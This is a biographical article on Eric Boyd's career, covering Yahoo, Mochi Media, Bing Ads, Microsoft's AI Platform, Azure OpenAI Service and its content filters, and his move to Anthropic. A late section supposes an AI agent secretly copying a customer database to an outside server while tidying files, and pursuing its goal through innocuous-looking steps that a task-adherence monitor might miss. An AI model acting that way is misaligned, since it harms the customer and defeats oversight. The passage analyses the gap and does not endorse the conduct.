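# Eric Boyd: Career at Microsoft's AI Platform and Move to Anthropic

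## From Yahoo and search advertising to Microsoft's AI Platform

Eric Boyd leads infrastructure at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He announced the job on 7 April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Poaches Microsoft Executive to Lead Infrastructure* (2026) reported, after nearly 17 years at Microsoft. For about eleven of those years he ran the AI Platform, the engineering team that built AI tools and hosted AI models for Microsoft's products and for customers of Azure, the company's cloud computing business. The team had about 1,500 people when he left, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Hires Microsoft AI Executive*. Its products included Azure OpenAI Service, which lets companies use OpenAI's models on Azure.

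Boyd came to AI from large web systems and advertising, and his published biographies mention no research post. He has a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to his MIT Technology Review speaker biography. In Microsoft's *IR Fireside Chat Series* (2023), he told investors in passing that he had been "a math major", while answering a question about capital spending. At MIT, he belonged to the blackjack team whose story the film *21* retells, VentureBeat noted in 2008.

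### Yahoo and Mochi Media

Boyd's first long job was at Yahoo, where he rose to vice president of platform engineering. A platform team builds the parts that many of a company's sites share, such as a single login system for mail and news. Boyd's group ran the membership, community and personalisation platforms, according to the press release in which Mochi Media (2008) announced his next job. He also managed the engineers who built the AT&T Yahoo! Internet service and similar products with other broadband companies.

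Accounts of how long he stayed at Yahoo differ slightly. The 2008 press release and his later Microsoft biographies give ten years. CRN's *Anthropic Taps Microsoft Azure AI Veteran For Infrastructure Role*, citing his LinkedIn profile, gives about nine, ending in 2008. Rounding could explain the difference. The Microsoft biographies are more misleading about his role, because they can be read as saying that he was a vice president for the whole decade. VentureBeat reported that he had worked at Yahoo as an engineer and product manager, most recently on member login, and the press release gives the vice presidency only as his latest post.

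In April 2008 he became vice president of engineering at Mochi Media, a San Francisco startup that sold advertising inside free online games. Its main product, MochiAds, gave independent developers code that showed an ad before a game began or between levels. Developers received a share of the revenue, and advertisers could choose their audience by website, type of game or location. Other sites freely copied and linked to the games, so the ads spread with them. Boyd compared the opportunity to what Google's AdSense had done for bloggers.

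Mochi Media was small compared with Yahoo but growing quickly. VentureBeat reported that users clicked on five to seven percent of the ads and that traffic was rising 20 percent a month. By November the network reached 70 million people a month across more than 5,000 games, according to a second company release (Mochi Media, 2008). These are the company's own figures, and it is hard to tell from them how much Boyd contributed to the growth, since he had been there for seven months. He left for Microsoft the next year. Shanda Games bought Mochi.

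### Running the engineering of search advertising

Microsoft hired Boyd in 2009 to create a search-advertising team in Silicon Valley. In 2011 he moved to Bellevue, near the company's headquarters, to lead development of what became Bing Ads, the system that sells the paid results on Microsoft's search engine. The product was still called adCenter then, and Microsoft's *Blog Posts* list the name change under September 2012. Several reports from 2026 merge the two jobs and say he ran Bing Ads development from the day he arrived, but the official biography, which separates the jobs by date and city, is the better source.

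Much of search advertising is an engineering problem with a tight deadline. For every search that might carry an ad, the system must work out what the query means, find advertisers who have bid on similar terms, estimate which ads the person is likely to click, run an auction and return the winning ads before the page finishes loading.

CRN, citing Boyd's LinkedIn profile, divides his responsibility into applications, large-scale serving systems and big-data analytics. Advertisers use the applications to set up campaigns and enter their keywords and bids. The serving systems choose ads in real time. Analytics turns the record of searches and clicks into reports for advertisers and data for improving the system. MediaPost's *Microsoft Fine-Tunes Bing Ads Toward Real-Time Reporting, PLA Services* (2014) gives an idea of the system's scale while Boyd was in charge of development. Advertisers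 then waited four hours for a report on campaign performance, and Microsoft wanted to cut the wait to 30 minutes. It also planned to raise the keyword limit from 100,000 to 1 million per campaign by the end of 2014.

A fair amount of Boyd's search advertising experience seems to have carried over to AI, though this is an inference from the two job descriptions and not Boyd's own claim. Rukmini Iyer, a Microsoft vice president who ran the algorithms behind search advertising some years after Boyd moved on, gives the best description of the shared problems. In Microsoft's *Tips on how to build an AI product team* (2021), Iyer describes putting very large models into a live product under strict limits on response time and processor use, and building the data pipelines that feed them. Her team also ran experiments offline and then with live traffic before releasing a model.

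An AI platform has the same problems. A model that works in a laboratory is of little use if it responds too slowly or if one broken machine takes it offline. When Boyd later explained to MIT Sloan Management Review what was hard about deploying AI, he talked about failure cases, failovers (moving work to a healthy machine when another breaks) and changes in load. He would have met all of these during his six years of keeping an ad auction running.

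The parallel has limits, since Iyer was describing 2021 and the models in Boyd's time were probably smaller. An advertising team also knows what its models are for, while a platform team must host models for products it has never seen and for customers who may use them in unexpected ways. Six years in search advertising would have prepared Boyd better for keeping models running than for deciding what customers should be able to do with them.

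### Two appointments and a disputed title

Boyd moved to AI in 2015, but the work he took over did not yet involve selling AI to Azure customers. Accounts of his career start to differ at this point.

The earliest dated description of Boyd's new job is from September 2017, when *Microsoft, Facebook Partner on AI Framework Interoperability* (Hernandez, 2017) gave his title as corporate vice president of AI Data and Infrastructure. Boyd was announcing the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), a file format that Microsoft and Facebook had developed together. Engineers build neural networks in software packages called frameworks. Each framework stored networks in its own way, so developers had to convert a network before moving it to another framework, which could cause long delays.

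ONNX gave AI frameworks a common way to describe neural networks. According to Microsoft's announcement, it represents a network as a list of steps, each of which calls a standard operation and passes its result forward, with no loops. A team could then train a network in one framework and run it in another, and a chipmaker could tune its hardware once for the shared format instead of once per framework. The first version focused on running trained networks. The project fit Boyd's job, which had "infrastructure" in its title.

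Boyd's larger appointment came on 29 March 2018, when chief executive Satya Nadella reorganized Microsoft's engineering divisions. *Satya Nadella email to employees* (Nadella, 2018) announced that Boyd would lead a new team, AI Cognitive Services & Platform, in Scott Guthrie's cloud division. The team brought together AI Platform, AI Fundamentals, Azure ML, AI Tools and Cognitive Services. It also included the group under Joseph Sirosh, who presented Azure's AI products to developers at a Microsoft conference that spring.

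Boyd began working on Microsoft's AI infrastructure in 2015 and began leading the AI products on Azure in 2018. His official biographies give only the first date, saying that he took up his "current role" in 2015. Even the version accompanying *AI Platforms*, a late 2023 episode of the podcast Data Skeptic, says this, although the role had grown a great deal by then. GeekWire, reporting his departure in 2026, dated his work on the AI Platform to 2015 and his work on Azure AI, which he took on at Nadella's request, to a few years later.

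Sources from the time do not support the same GeekWire report's statement that Boyd became "president of the AI Platform in 2015". *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also describes a promotion to president that year. Boyd was a general manager during his Bing Ads years, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing Ads Executives Share Plans To Make Bing A Better Ad Platform*. He was a corporate vice president in September 2017, and GeekWire used that title in its report on the 2018 reorganisation. He still held it when he spoke to investors in March 2023 and when he appeared at an event held by the chipmaker AMD in June 2025.

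Boyd was still at Microsoft when the description of *Microsoft on Getting Beyond the Pilot Phase*, a Tech Disruptors podcast episode that was online by March 2026, gave his title as "President". He was therefore most likely promoted between the middle of 2025 and early 2026. The later reports probably took his last title and attached it to the year he joined the team. This small error makes the 2015 job sound much more senior than it was.

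### The AI Platform before ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the AI Platform served companies that rented its products through Azure and other teams inside Microsoft that built on many of the same tools. Soon after the release, Boyd told MIT Sloan Management Review that his organisation had two main parts, one that made tools for people who wanted to train their own models and one that supplied finished models.

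Azure Machine Learning was the first part. It handled most of the steps of building and deploying a model in one place. A company that wants to predict which customers will cancel a subscription, for instance, has to prepare its records, reserve computers, train several versions of a model, compare them and make the best one available to its other software. In 2018 Microsoft added a Python kit that let data scientists reserve machines, train and deploy a model, and collect its predictions. The service also showed a team's experiments side by side. Boyd said that Bing, Office and Azure used the same tools, and that anyone using an AI feature in Office or Teams was calling a model hosted on Azure Machine Learning.

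Customers using Cognitive Services did not have to train models at all. Microsoft supplied ready-made models for speech, vision and language, which developers called over the web. A developer's program sent a recording or a picture, and the service returned a transcript or a description. Microsoft said more than a million developers had tried the services by the spring of 2018, although trying a service takes much less commitment than building a business on it.

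In 2018, Microsoft introduced Cognitive Search, which extracted text from a company's files, including scanned pages, picked out names and key phrases, and stored the results in an index that employees could search. A hospital could use it to find every document that mentioned a particular drug, including scanned ones.

Boyd's organisation also ran internal platforms that customers never saw. These gave groups across Microsoft data, a means of running experiments and access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. GPUs are expensive, and a team that buys its own will leave them idle part of the time. Boyd told investors in 2023 that Bing, Office and much of the company's internal training drew on a common pool, which brought economies of scale. His team kept these internal systems as it added more public products, and the later biography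 on Microsoft's *Eric Boyd posts* still mentions them.

### Speech recognition, from the laboratory to Azure

Boyd told MIT Sloan Management Review that "basically everything" his team had done in AI grew out of something Microsoft needed for itself. His example was speech recognition.

The work began at Microsoft Research, which had existed for about 30 years by then. Boyd said that Microsoft had been first to match human performance in a number of AI fields. But a model that produces good research results may be far too slow or costly for a product. His engineers went through the models one at a time, making each as efficient as they could and working out how to run it for very large numbers of people.

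Microsoft next used the speech models internally to produce transcripts in Teams, its software for meetings and calls, so it could find out how they performed on real conversations at scale. It offered what Boyd called "those exact same things" to Azure customers only after that. He had in mind firms that needed speech recognition in a product but did not want to become experts in it. He added that the service's quality improved every month and that his team had data to prove it, though he gave no figures.

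As with speech, Microsoft used its machine-learning tools for programmers, ML.NET, internally first. Its Bing, Office and Windows teams had worked with them for years before the company released a public preview in 2018. Faults found by internal teams may never reach paying customers. Jessica Hawk, who ran marketing for Microsoft's data and AI products, told investors in 2023 that the company's own engineering teams were its largest customer and probably its most demanding one.

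Still, a product that works for Microsoft may not work for a hospital or a small manufacturer, and Boyd said that meeting outside customers also showed his team where companies were struggling. Transcription in Teams is also a weaker test than it appears. Boyd noted in the same interview that a person can go all day without turning it on, but nobody can use a search engine without using AI.

Boyd also did not lead all of the work of turning speech research into products. The 2018 memo that gave him Cognitive Services moved the company's speech and vision teams to a new group under Alex Kipman, the inventor of the HoloLens headset. By the time of the MIT Sloan interview, Boyd was describing speech and vision as models that his own team built, so the work must have come to him in between.

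By the time of the interview, the practice had just stopped covering the whole business. Boyd named ChatGPT as his proudest moment in AI and talked at length about the image generator DALL-E, both of which came from OpenAI.

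## Azure OpenAI Service: bringing OpenAI's models to companies

Azure OpenAI Service lets a customer's software send a question or a document to one of OpenAI's models over the web and receive a reply. Customers pay by the amount of text. Boyd's team ran the service, but OpenAI supplied the models, whereas Microsoft had developed its speech recognition itself.

Azure OpenAI Service grew out of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 the next year, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft gives enterprises preview of Azure OpenAI service* (2021). GPT-3 was a large language model, a system that had learned patterns from billions of pages of text and could summarise documents, answer questions and write computer code. The licence let Microsoft build GPT-3 into its own products, while OpenAI continued to sell access to the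 model.

### What customers got from Microsoft

OpenAI sold that access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, but some potential customers wanted more than the API offered. Microsoft's first announcement of the service, *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, listed extra security, control over who could use the models, private networking, data protection and the capacity to scale up. A Microsoft executive also told VentureBeat that customers would pay for the models through their ordinary Azure bill.

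Microsoft tells customers that it runs the same models as OpenAI and that the two companies develop the APIs jointly to make switching between them easy. In Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service* (2023), Boyd wrote that Azure also provided the core computing power for OpenAI's own API. A company choosing between the two sellers was therefore mostly choosing between their contracts and security controls.

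In 2021, Boyd argued that the product's appeal was how little work it required. He said that "this very large model is now itself the platform": a company could show GPT-3 a few examples of the output it wanted, a technique called few-shot learning, and get useful results without a data science team or thousands of GPUs. Such a company could skip much of the training work that Azure Machine Learning supported.

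### From request to reply

Before an insurer's program can use the service to summarise a long claim file, it has to sign in. The insurer's administrators decide what each person and program may do. Even a senior administrator needs a specific role to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples.

The program then sends the file to an endpoint, the web address where the service receives requests. The insurer can set up a private endpoint, which gives the service an address inside the insurer's network and keeps the traffic off the public internet.

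The request goes to a copy of the model that Microsoft hosts on Azure. According to Microsoft's data rules, this copy does not interact with ChatGPT, OpenAI's API or any other service OpenAI operates. Filters check the text going in and coming out, and the summary goes back to the insurer's program. Microsoft charges for the processing even if a filter blocks the result, but not for a request that fails at sign-in.

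Where Microsoft processes the text depends on the type of deployment the insurer has bought. With a standard deployment, Microsoft processes it within the geography the insurer chose. With a "DataZone" deployment, it may use any location within a larger zone, such as the United States, and with a "Global" one, any location where it runs the model. In all three cases, data that the service stores stays in the insurer's chosen geography.

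The model does not retain the claim file. Microsoft does not make prompts or replies available to OpenAI, and it does not train foundation models on them without the customer's permission. Some optional features do store data. For example, a chatbot needs a record of yesterday's conversation to continue it, and the customer can delete that record.

If Microsoft's automated systems detect signs of abuse, they can select a sample of a customer's prompts and replies for review. AI models do most of the reviewing, and Microsoft employees provide a further check. Approved customers can opt out of human review and the storage that goes with it, although automated review may continue.

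The earlier rule was broader. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) reported that in June 2023 Microsoft stored all prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse, unless a customer had obtained an exemption. "Private" then meant private from OpenAI and from other customers, but a hospital or a bank would have needed to know that Microsoft could still keep a copy.

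### From invitation to general sale

Microsoft opened the service in stages over about 14 months. It announced Azure OpenAI Service at its Ignite conference in November 2021, but only invited customers could use it. On 24 May 2022, at its Build conference, Microsoft began a limited preview and let any customer apply. According to Microsoft's *Public preview* (2022), approved customers could choose among 25 OpenAI models, including Codex, which wrote code.

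Both announcements quote Boyd but don't carry his byline. Jennifer Langston, who covered research for Microsoft, wrote the 2021 article, which also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Microsoft's *Build* article of May 2022, Boyd said the interesting thing was how many uses a single model could support.

Boyd's byline is on the next three:

- **17 January 2023.** Boyd announced general availability, the point at which a preview becomes a regular product. The models on offer included GPT-3.5, Codex and DALL-E 2, and ChatGPT was to follow "soon". He added that Microsoft ran its own products on the same service, among them the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.
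- **9 March 2023.** Boyd announced a preview of ChatGPT for developers to build into their own applications. Microsoft's *ChatGPT is now available in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023) put the number of customers at more than 1,000. One was the ODP Corporation, which was building a chatbot for its human resources staff.
- **21 March 2023.** Boyd announced a preview of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI had released that month. Existing customers had to apply for it separately.

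When the service became generally available in January, companies still had to apply and describe what they planned to build. Microsoft has since dropped the registration form for most of the models.

The two March posts also show that GPT-4, the better model, cost much more than ChatGPT. Microsoft charged by the token, which is usually a word or part of one. ChatGPT cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. The basic version of GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, according to Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023). A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would have cost 0.3 cents with ChatGPT and 6 cents with GPT-4, 20 times as much. That difference could decide which model a company used to summarise millions of documents.

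The service continues as Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models. On 17 November 2026, months after Boyd left, Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models generally available there, which Naomi Moneypenny announced in a post.

### Boyd's part and OpenAI's part

A byline on a company blog shows which executive backed an announcement. It is weaker evidence of who wrote the text, and weaker still of who did the work. Boyd also tended to say "we" when he talked about OpenAI. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that "we" powered all the infrastructure behind OpenAI and brought its products to market. He later told VentureBeat that the two companies worked together in all phases of building and developing the models.

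OpenAI built GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, while Microsoft supplied the computers. Boyd wrote in his January post that ChatGPT was trained and ran on Azure, and his pride in "the ChatGPT work" was probably about that contribution. The GPT-4 post divides the credit more carefully, attributing the model's safety training to OpenAI's research and the safety system around the model to Microsoft.

Several people at Microsoft also shared the work. According to Microsoft's biography of Boyd, his team was responsible for deploying models, making them run efficiently and developing Azure OpenAI Service. Dominic Divakaruni led the product day to day as group product manager, and Sarah Bird led the work on responsible AI. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on the investment and the licence under Nadella. He also announced the service's general availability in January 2023, as the Microsoft blogger carlottacaste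 noted in *Azure OpenAI Service is now generally available* (2023). Boyd was responsible for turning the agreements into a service that companies could buy and depend on.

### CarMax and the 1986 Ford Tempo

Boyd's favourite example of a customer was CarMax, the largest used-car retailer in the United States. CarMax wanted a web page about every car it might sell, partly to attract visitors from search engines. One of the pages was to be about the 1986 Ford Tempo, Boyd's first car. He called it "a piece of garbage" and told MIT Sloan Management Review that he brought it up whenever he talked about CarMax.

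CarMax used GPT-3 to condense its customer reviews into a couple of sentences for each make, model and year. A popular car could have thousands of reviews. Boyd stressed that editors could check the results, which fitted his wider view of AI as a tool that helps people do their work.

According to published figures, CarMax turned 100,000 reviews into 5,000 summaries in a few months, and one of its engineers said that the editorial team would have needed 11 years. That works out at fewer than two summaries per working day, which is slow for a whole team, so the engineer was probably assuming that the editors would have kept up their other work.

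According to Microsoft's *CarMax puts customers first with car research tools* (2022), CarMax employees reviewed every text and approved 80 percent, which Boyd did not mention. If that rate held for all 5,000 summaries, they rejected about 1,000, so the review was necessary. Boyd also said that a customer could run the model for "a couple of hours" and get a great deal done. That may be true of generating the text, but the whole project took months.

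CarMax had also started on OpenAI's own API. Its cloud architect, Kevin Hopwood, said the move to Azure was "almost comically easy" because the team only had to change the endpoint. The example is therefore good evidence of what GPT-3 could do for a retailer, but only partial evidence of the value of Microsoft's service. CarMax said Azure gave it security, made its models easier to manage, and let it run a custom model at scale and then discard it.

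### The OpenAI leadership crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. Companies that had built products on OpenAI's models had reason to worry, and so did Microsoft, which had put the same models into Bing, Office and GitHub Copilot. Boyd gave his interview to VentureBeat a few weeks later.

Boyd said the service had more than 18,000 customers, up from just over 1,000 in March. He did not say how much they used it, and a company running a small trial may count the same as one that depends on the service. He was confident that Microsoft had everything it needed to keep working with OpenAI. He said Microsoft took OpenAI's models and hosted them "completely on Azure", so customers got the same privacy and security promises as for their email and documents. He also said GPT-4 had been on the market for a year, though his post had announced the preview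 less than nine months earlier.

Adam Selipsky, who ran Amazon's cloud business, had just said that companies did not want a cloud provider "beholden primarily to one model provider". The interviewer asked Boyd whether Microsoft's heavy reliance on OpenAI was a vulnerability. "I don't see it that way at all," Boyd replied. He said that the partnership had produced the world's leading models, and that Microsoft also worked with other companies, including Meta, whose Llama 2 model was available on Azure.

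Hosting the models addresses the most immediate worry, because the copies on Azure would probably have kept running even if OpenAI had fallen apart that month. It gives much less assurance about where the next model would come from. Boyd said that the best frontier models came from OpenAI, so a customer who needed the best had no equal alternative on Azure. He was also responsible for selling the service, and could hardly have told its customers that they were exposed.

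Customer numbers continued to grow, but the later figures cover Foundry, the broader platform that now includes OpenAI's models along with many others. CIO Dive reported 80,000 Foundry customers in October 2025, while Boyd was still at Microsoft, and Microsoft (2026) gave a figure of 100,000 on an earnings call in July 2026. These totals cannot be compared directly with the 18,000.

Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their ties. On 27 April, 20 days after Boyd announced his move to Anthropic, Microsoft (2026) published terms under which it keeps its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. OpenAI's products will normally reach Azure first, but OpenAI can sell all of them through any other cloud. A company that wants OpenAI's models with the controls of a large cloud provider may therefore no longer need Azure.

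Microsoft has been reducing its own dependence too. On the July call, Nadella described a new system for the company's products that keeps the rest of the software separate from any one family of models. He said one benefit was business continuity, "because every model is substitutable".

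## Safety tools for customers and Boyd's views on responsible AI

The filters that check text entering and leaving Azure OpenAI Service became a separate product, Azure AI Content Safety, in 2023. Microsoft released a preview in May and made the product generally available in October. Customers could then use it with other companies' models or on their own users' posts and pictures. Boyd said in Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users from the classroom* that a standalone product would serve a much wider range of businesses.

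Microsoft's *Eric Boyd* biography lists "Responsible AI/Content Safety" among the products his team developed, but Sarah Bird led the work. In 2023 she was a product manager in charge of responsible AI for Microsoft's foundational technologies. By December 2025 she was chief product officer of responsible AI, according to Axios' *AI customers demand responsible development, Microsoft exec says* (2025). Masters of Scale, a podcast producer, credits her with creating Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft now sells as *Foundry Safety*.

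### How the filter works

Azure AI Content Safety checks text and images for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. For each category, a model estimates whether the content is safe or of low, medium or high severity. These labels are based on scores from 0 to 7, according to *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, a guide to connecting the service from the software company WSO2. Scores of 0 and 1 count as safe, 2 and 3 as low, 4 and 5 as medium, and 6 and 7 as high.

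The customer sets a threshold for each category, and the filter blocks or flags anything at or above it. Low is therefore the strictest setting and High the most lenient. Microsoft's documentation mistakenly labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", so an administrator who trusted the labels could loosen the filter while trying to tighten it.

Customers can check both the user's request and the model's reply. The energy company Shell did this on its internal AI platform, where the filter examined each input and output before employees saw the result. For text models in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft sets the default threshold to Medium in all four categories, for both requests and replies. Other default checks screen for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules and for copyrighted text or code in its replies.

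Suppose someone writes a scene for a fantasy game in which a knight kills a guard in a sword fight. Under Microsoft's definitions, violence in fiction has low severity if the text does not glorify it. A gaming site that keeps the Medium threshold will allow the scene, while a school that has chosen Low will block it, even though the filter gives it the same score in both cases. Bird used gaming and classrooms to explain why customers need different settings.

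Choosing Low for every category would be a mistake for a school, though. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone struggling after a friend's suicide who asks for advice. A school with that threshold would block a student asking for help. The school could set a different threshold for self-harm, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

Even the default setting may block some material in history lessons. The definitions place historical references to genocide and the Holocaust at medium severity for violence, even when the text doesn't endorse them. But they also list history and education among the safe contexts for violent terms, so a school would have to test the filter to find out which rule applies.

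### Limited Access

Limited Access is Microsoft's procedure for vetting customers of its more sensitive AI services, which have included tools for identifying people by their faces. The earlier rules, set out in Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, allowed only approved enterprise customers and partners to use OpenAI's models on Azure. They had to submit another form to add a use after their first application. Microsoft could refuse access at its sole discretion.

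Microsoft no longer requires the form for most models, although in September 2025 it still required registration for GPT-5-codex, a coding model. It now mainly vets customers who want weaker safeguards. Any customer can adjust the filter thresholds, but customers need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, or to change how Microsoft monitors for abuse. Only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply.

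Limiting who can apply for full control of the content filters can shut out organisations with a good reason to want it. In a post on Microsoft's forum, *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, Garcia Munoz (2024) described a nonprofit building chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The filters treated some of its material as sensitive. Only managed customers could apply for full control and, according to the documentation, no one could become a managed customer at the time. Another forum user, nonplasmic (2025), complained in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* that the filters were too strict and that Microsoft had refused permission to remove them. Two forum posts are not enough to show how common the problem is.

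### The EdChat pilot

When Microsoft launched its Azure AI Content Safety filter, it used EdChat as an example, a chatbot that South Australia's Department for Education tested in 2023. Nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers at eight secondary schools used it for research on subjects from cell division to *Of Mice and Men*. The filter checked students' questions and the chatbot's replies.

The department had worried about exposing students to harmful content, and the filter made it comfortable enough to run a trial. Simon Chapman, the department's director of digital architecture, called the filter "a must-have" and said the department could not have moved so quickly without it.

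The story is much weaker evidence that the filter worked well. Microsoft did not publish how many harmful replies reached students or how many legitimate questions the filter blocked, and the department was still evaluating the results. Chapman said the filter had blocked inappropriate questions, but to find out what it missed, someone would have had to read a sample of the conversations it allowed.

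### How often the filter is wrong

The most detailed figures come from *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), by Hu, Park and colleagues at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, deliberately including a large share of harmful ones. The team sent them to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with the filter off and had people rate the replies. It then compared different places to put Azure AI Content Safety, with its threshold set to Medium.

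| What the filter checked | Harmful replies shown, out of 46 | Useful replies shown, out of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 1,175 |
| Replies only | 30 | 1,071 |
| Prompts only | 16 | 598 |
| Prompts and replies | 12 | 573 |

When the filter checked only replies, it missed 30 of the 46 harmful ones. It blocked 120 replies in all, 104 of which people had judged harmless. That is a poor result, even on a difficult set of prompts.

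Checking prompts too, as Microsoft does by default, let through only 12 harmful replies but cut the number of useful ones by almost half. That figure overstates the loss, because Hu and colleagues counted a clear, relevant refusal as useful, and the input filter blocked many harmful prompts that the model would have declined on its own. An ordinary business would also see far fewer harmful prompts, so its rates of blocking and exposure should be much lower.

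An outside study, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested the product on a broader range of risks. It compared 19 filters using examples based on more than 150 safety policies. Azure's filter caught 12.7 percent of the unsafe examples for social media messaging, 1.8 percent for education and none for finance. Amazon's equivalent caught 27.9, 43.9 and 53 percent, respectively.

The comparison is partly unfair to Microsoft, since its four categories don't cover, for example, academic dishonesty or insider trading. The researchers' affiliations also included Virtue AI, an AI security company. But a school would still want to know that the filter covers so little of what education policies prohibit.

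*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an independent audit, measured both kinds of error in the older Azure Content Moderator. On a set of long online comments, the tool wrongly flagged 20.4 percent of the harmless ones and missed 28.1 percent of the hateful ones. It missed 63.9 percent of the hateful examples in a set that avoided slurs and other obvious signs. Microsoft had promised that its newer product, Azure AI Content Safety, would handle context better and produce fewer false alarms, but the audit did not test that product.

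### What Boyd said about responsible AI

Boyd's fullest statements on responsible AI come from two interviews. He gave the first to MIT Sloan Management Review shortly after ChatGPT's release, probably in December 2022. In it, he said Microsoft had an obligation to think through all of a product's possible effects and reduce the harmful ones as part of releasing it.

He was describing the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for developing AI products. The company adopted general principles in 2018 and published the standard in 2022, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Data & AI* (2023). Product teams carry out an impact assessment, considering how people might use the product and what could go wrong.

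According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, a system that could affect someone's physical safety, human rights or opportunities in life counts as a "sensitive use", and its team must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI and take further steps. Teams also consider foreseeable uses that they did not design or test the product for.

Asked what worried him about AI, Boyd named responsible use and making sure the benefits reached everyone. He gave the example of medicine, where a model that gives advice must not be biased against some groups of patients. Microsoft had worked with Britain's National Health Service on how to tell whether a model was fair. He said that a company that builds AI "in an uninformed way" is responsible for the result.

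Boyd also thought governments had to decide some questions. "If you leave that up to corporations, corporations will make different decisions," he said. Microsoft did not offer face recognition to police, but it could not stop other companies from doing so, and he wanted government to regulate the technology. This is a sensible argument for regulation, because a customer refused by one company may just go to a competitor.

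In the second interview, with VentureBeat in late 2023, Boyd discussed hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact. Microsoft was trying to reduce it by fine-tuning models and by giving them relevant data along with the question. Boyd also said that people should remain in charge of the work, and that a programmer using a copilot is "still the author" of the code. He compared a model's mistakes to those of a person who misspeaks in conversation, where the listener corrects the error and moves on.

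That works only if the listener notices. The interviewer pointed out that Microsoft advised against using Azure OpenAI where the stakes were high or where accurate, current information was crucial, and asked whether the company would soon remove those warnings. Boyd gave no date but said customers would become more comfortable as they learned what to expect from the models. He also described products from Nuance, Microsoft's medical software company, that used the models to help document doctors' conversations with patients. A doctor can correct such a record, but a busy one may miss a plausible mistake.

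Boyd said interpretability, the effort to understand why a model gives a particular answer, was at "early stages". Microsoft had released tools that helped people understand simpler models, but it was still unclear how to extend such methods to large ones. He declined to predict how quickly that would happen.

### Adjustable safeguards and models with their own goals

Boyd told VentureBeat that customers would have "the tools and dials to set those safety systems where they want them". This is in tension with his earlier point that companies left to themselves will make different decisions. A customer can raise all four thresholds to High without asking Microsoft. The filter will then pass medium-severity text, which by Microsoft's definitions includes instructions for a violent act against a person. The model may still refuse to write such instructions, and Microsoft still monitors for abuse,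 but the customer has removed one of the protections.

Boyd replied that companies in different industries have their own standards and regulations, and Microsoft has to work with them. His point is largely sound, since a hospital's chatbot must be able to discuss injuries that a children's game should not describe, and Microsoft cannot choose the right setting for every customer. The approval rule also keeps most customers from turning the filters off altogether, but it does not ensure that they choose sensible settings.

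The settings are easier to get wrong for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Microsoft's guardrails for agents, which are still in preview, can check the user's request, what the agent sends to other programs, what comes back, and the final reply. But a guardrail that a developer assigns to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the new guardrail doesn't check the agent's exchanges with other programs for violence, nothing does, even if the model's guardrail would have.

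A more basic objection is that content filters do not address a model that pursues its own goals. For example, an agent asked to tidy a company's files might copy the customer database to an outside server. It could do this without writing anything hateful, violent, sexual or about self-harm, so a filter for those categories would not stop it.

Microsoft's closest tool for this problem is Task Adherence, which is also in preview. It compares an agent's behaviour with the user's instructions and flags mismatches, such as using the wrong tool or sending it the wrong data. It could well catch the copied database, but it would probably be less effective against a model that pursued its own goal through steps that each looked like part of the job.

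Boyd does not seem to have answered this objection in public. When VentureBeat's interviewer said that safety issues had apparently divided OpenAI's leaders, Boyd talked about Microsoft's confidence in the partnership and its choice of models. None of his known statements at Microsoft from 2024 to 2026 addresses catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The description of his interview with Bloomberg Intelligence, online by March 2026, lists data security, giving models the right context, testing prompts and controlling costs. He was usually talking to business audiences about products, so his silence is weak evidence of what he believed.

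## Foundry, the CoreAI reorganisation and the move to Anthropic

In late 2023, soon after the OpenAI leadership crisis, VentureBeat asked Boyd whether Azure would offer more models from companies other than OpenAI, perhaps Anthropic. "We've got some things cooking, that's for sure," he said. A Microsoft spokeswoman declined to give details.

Most of the other companies' models already on Azure, such as Llama 2, were open models, which anyone can download and run. Customers could also get models from Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Microsoft had released a family of five of its own. The leading closed models on Azure, which customers can use only through a service, came from OpenAI, while Amazon was already selling Anthropic's. Companies often find closed models quicker to adopt because they come with more support, so the lack of leading closed models from companies other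 than OpenAI was a gap in what Boyd's team could sell.

Microsoft launched Azure AI Foundry, its platform for choosing models and building AI applications, at its Ignite conference in November 2024. The launch was partly a renaming, since the Foundry website had been Azure AI Studio, which Boyd was promoting in 2023. Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models in November 2025 and renamed the platform Microsoft Foundry at about the same time. The consultancy Gofore's *MS Ignite 2025 from AI perspective* (2025) used the new name after that year's conference, and Microsoft (2026) was using it on its developer blog by February.

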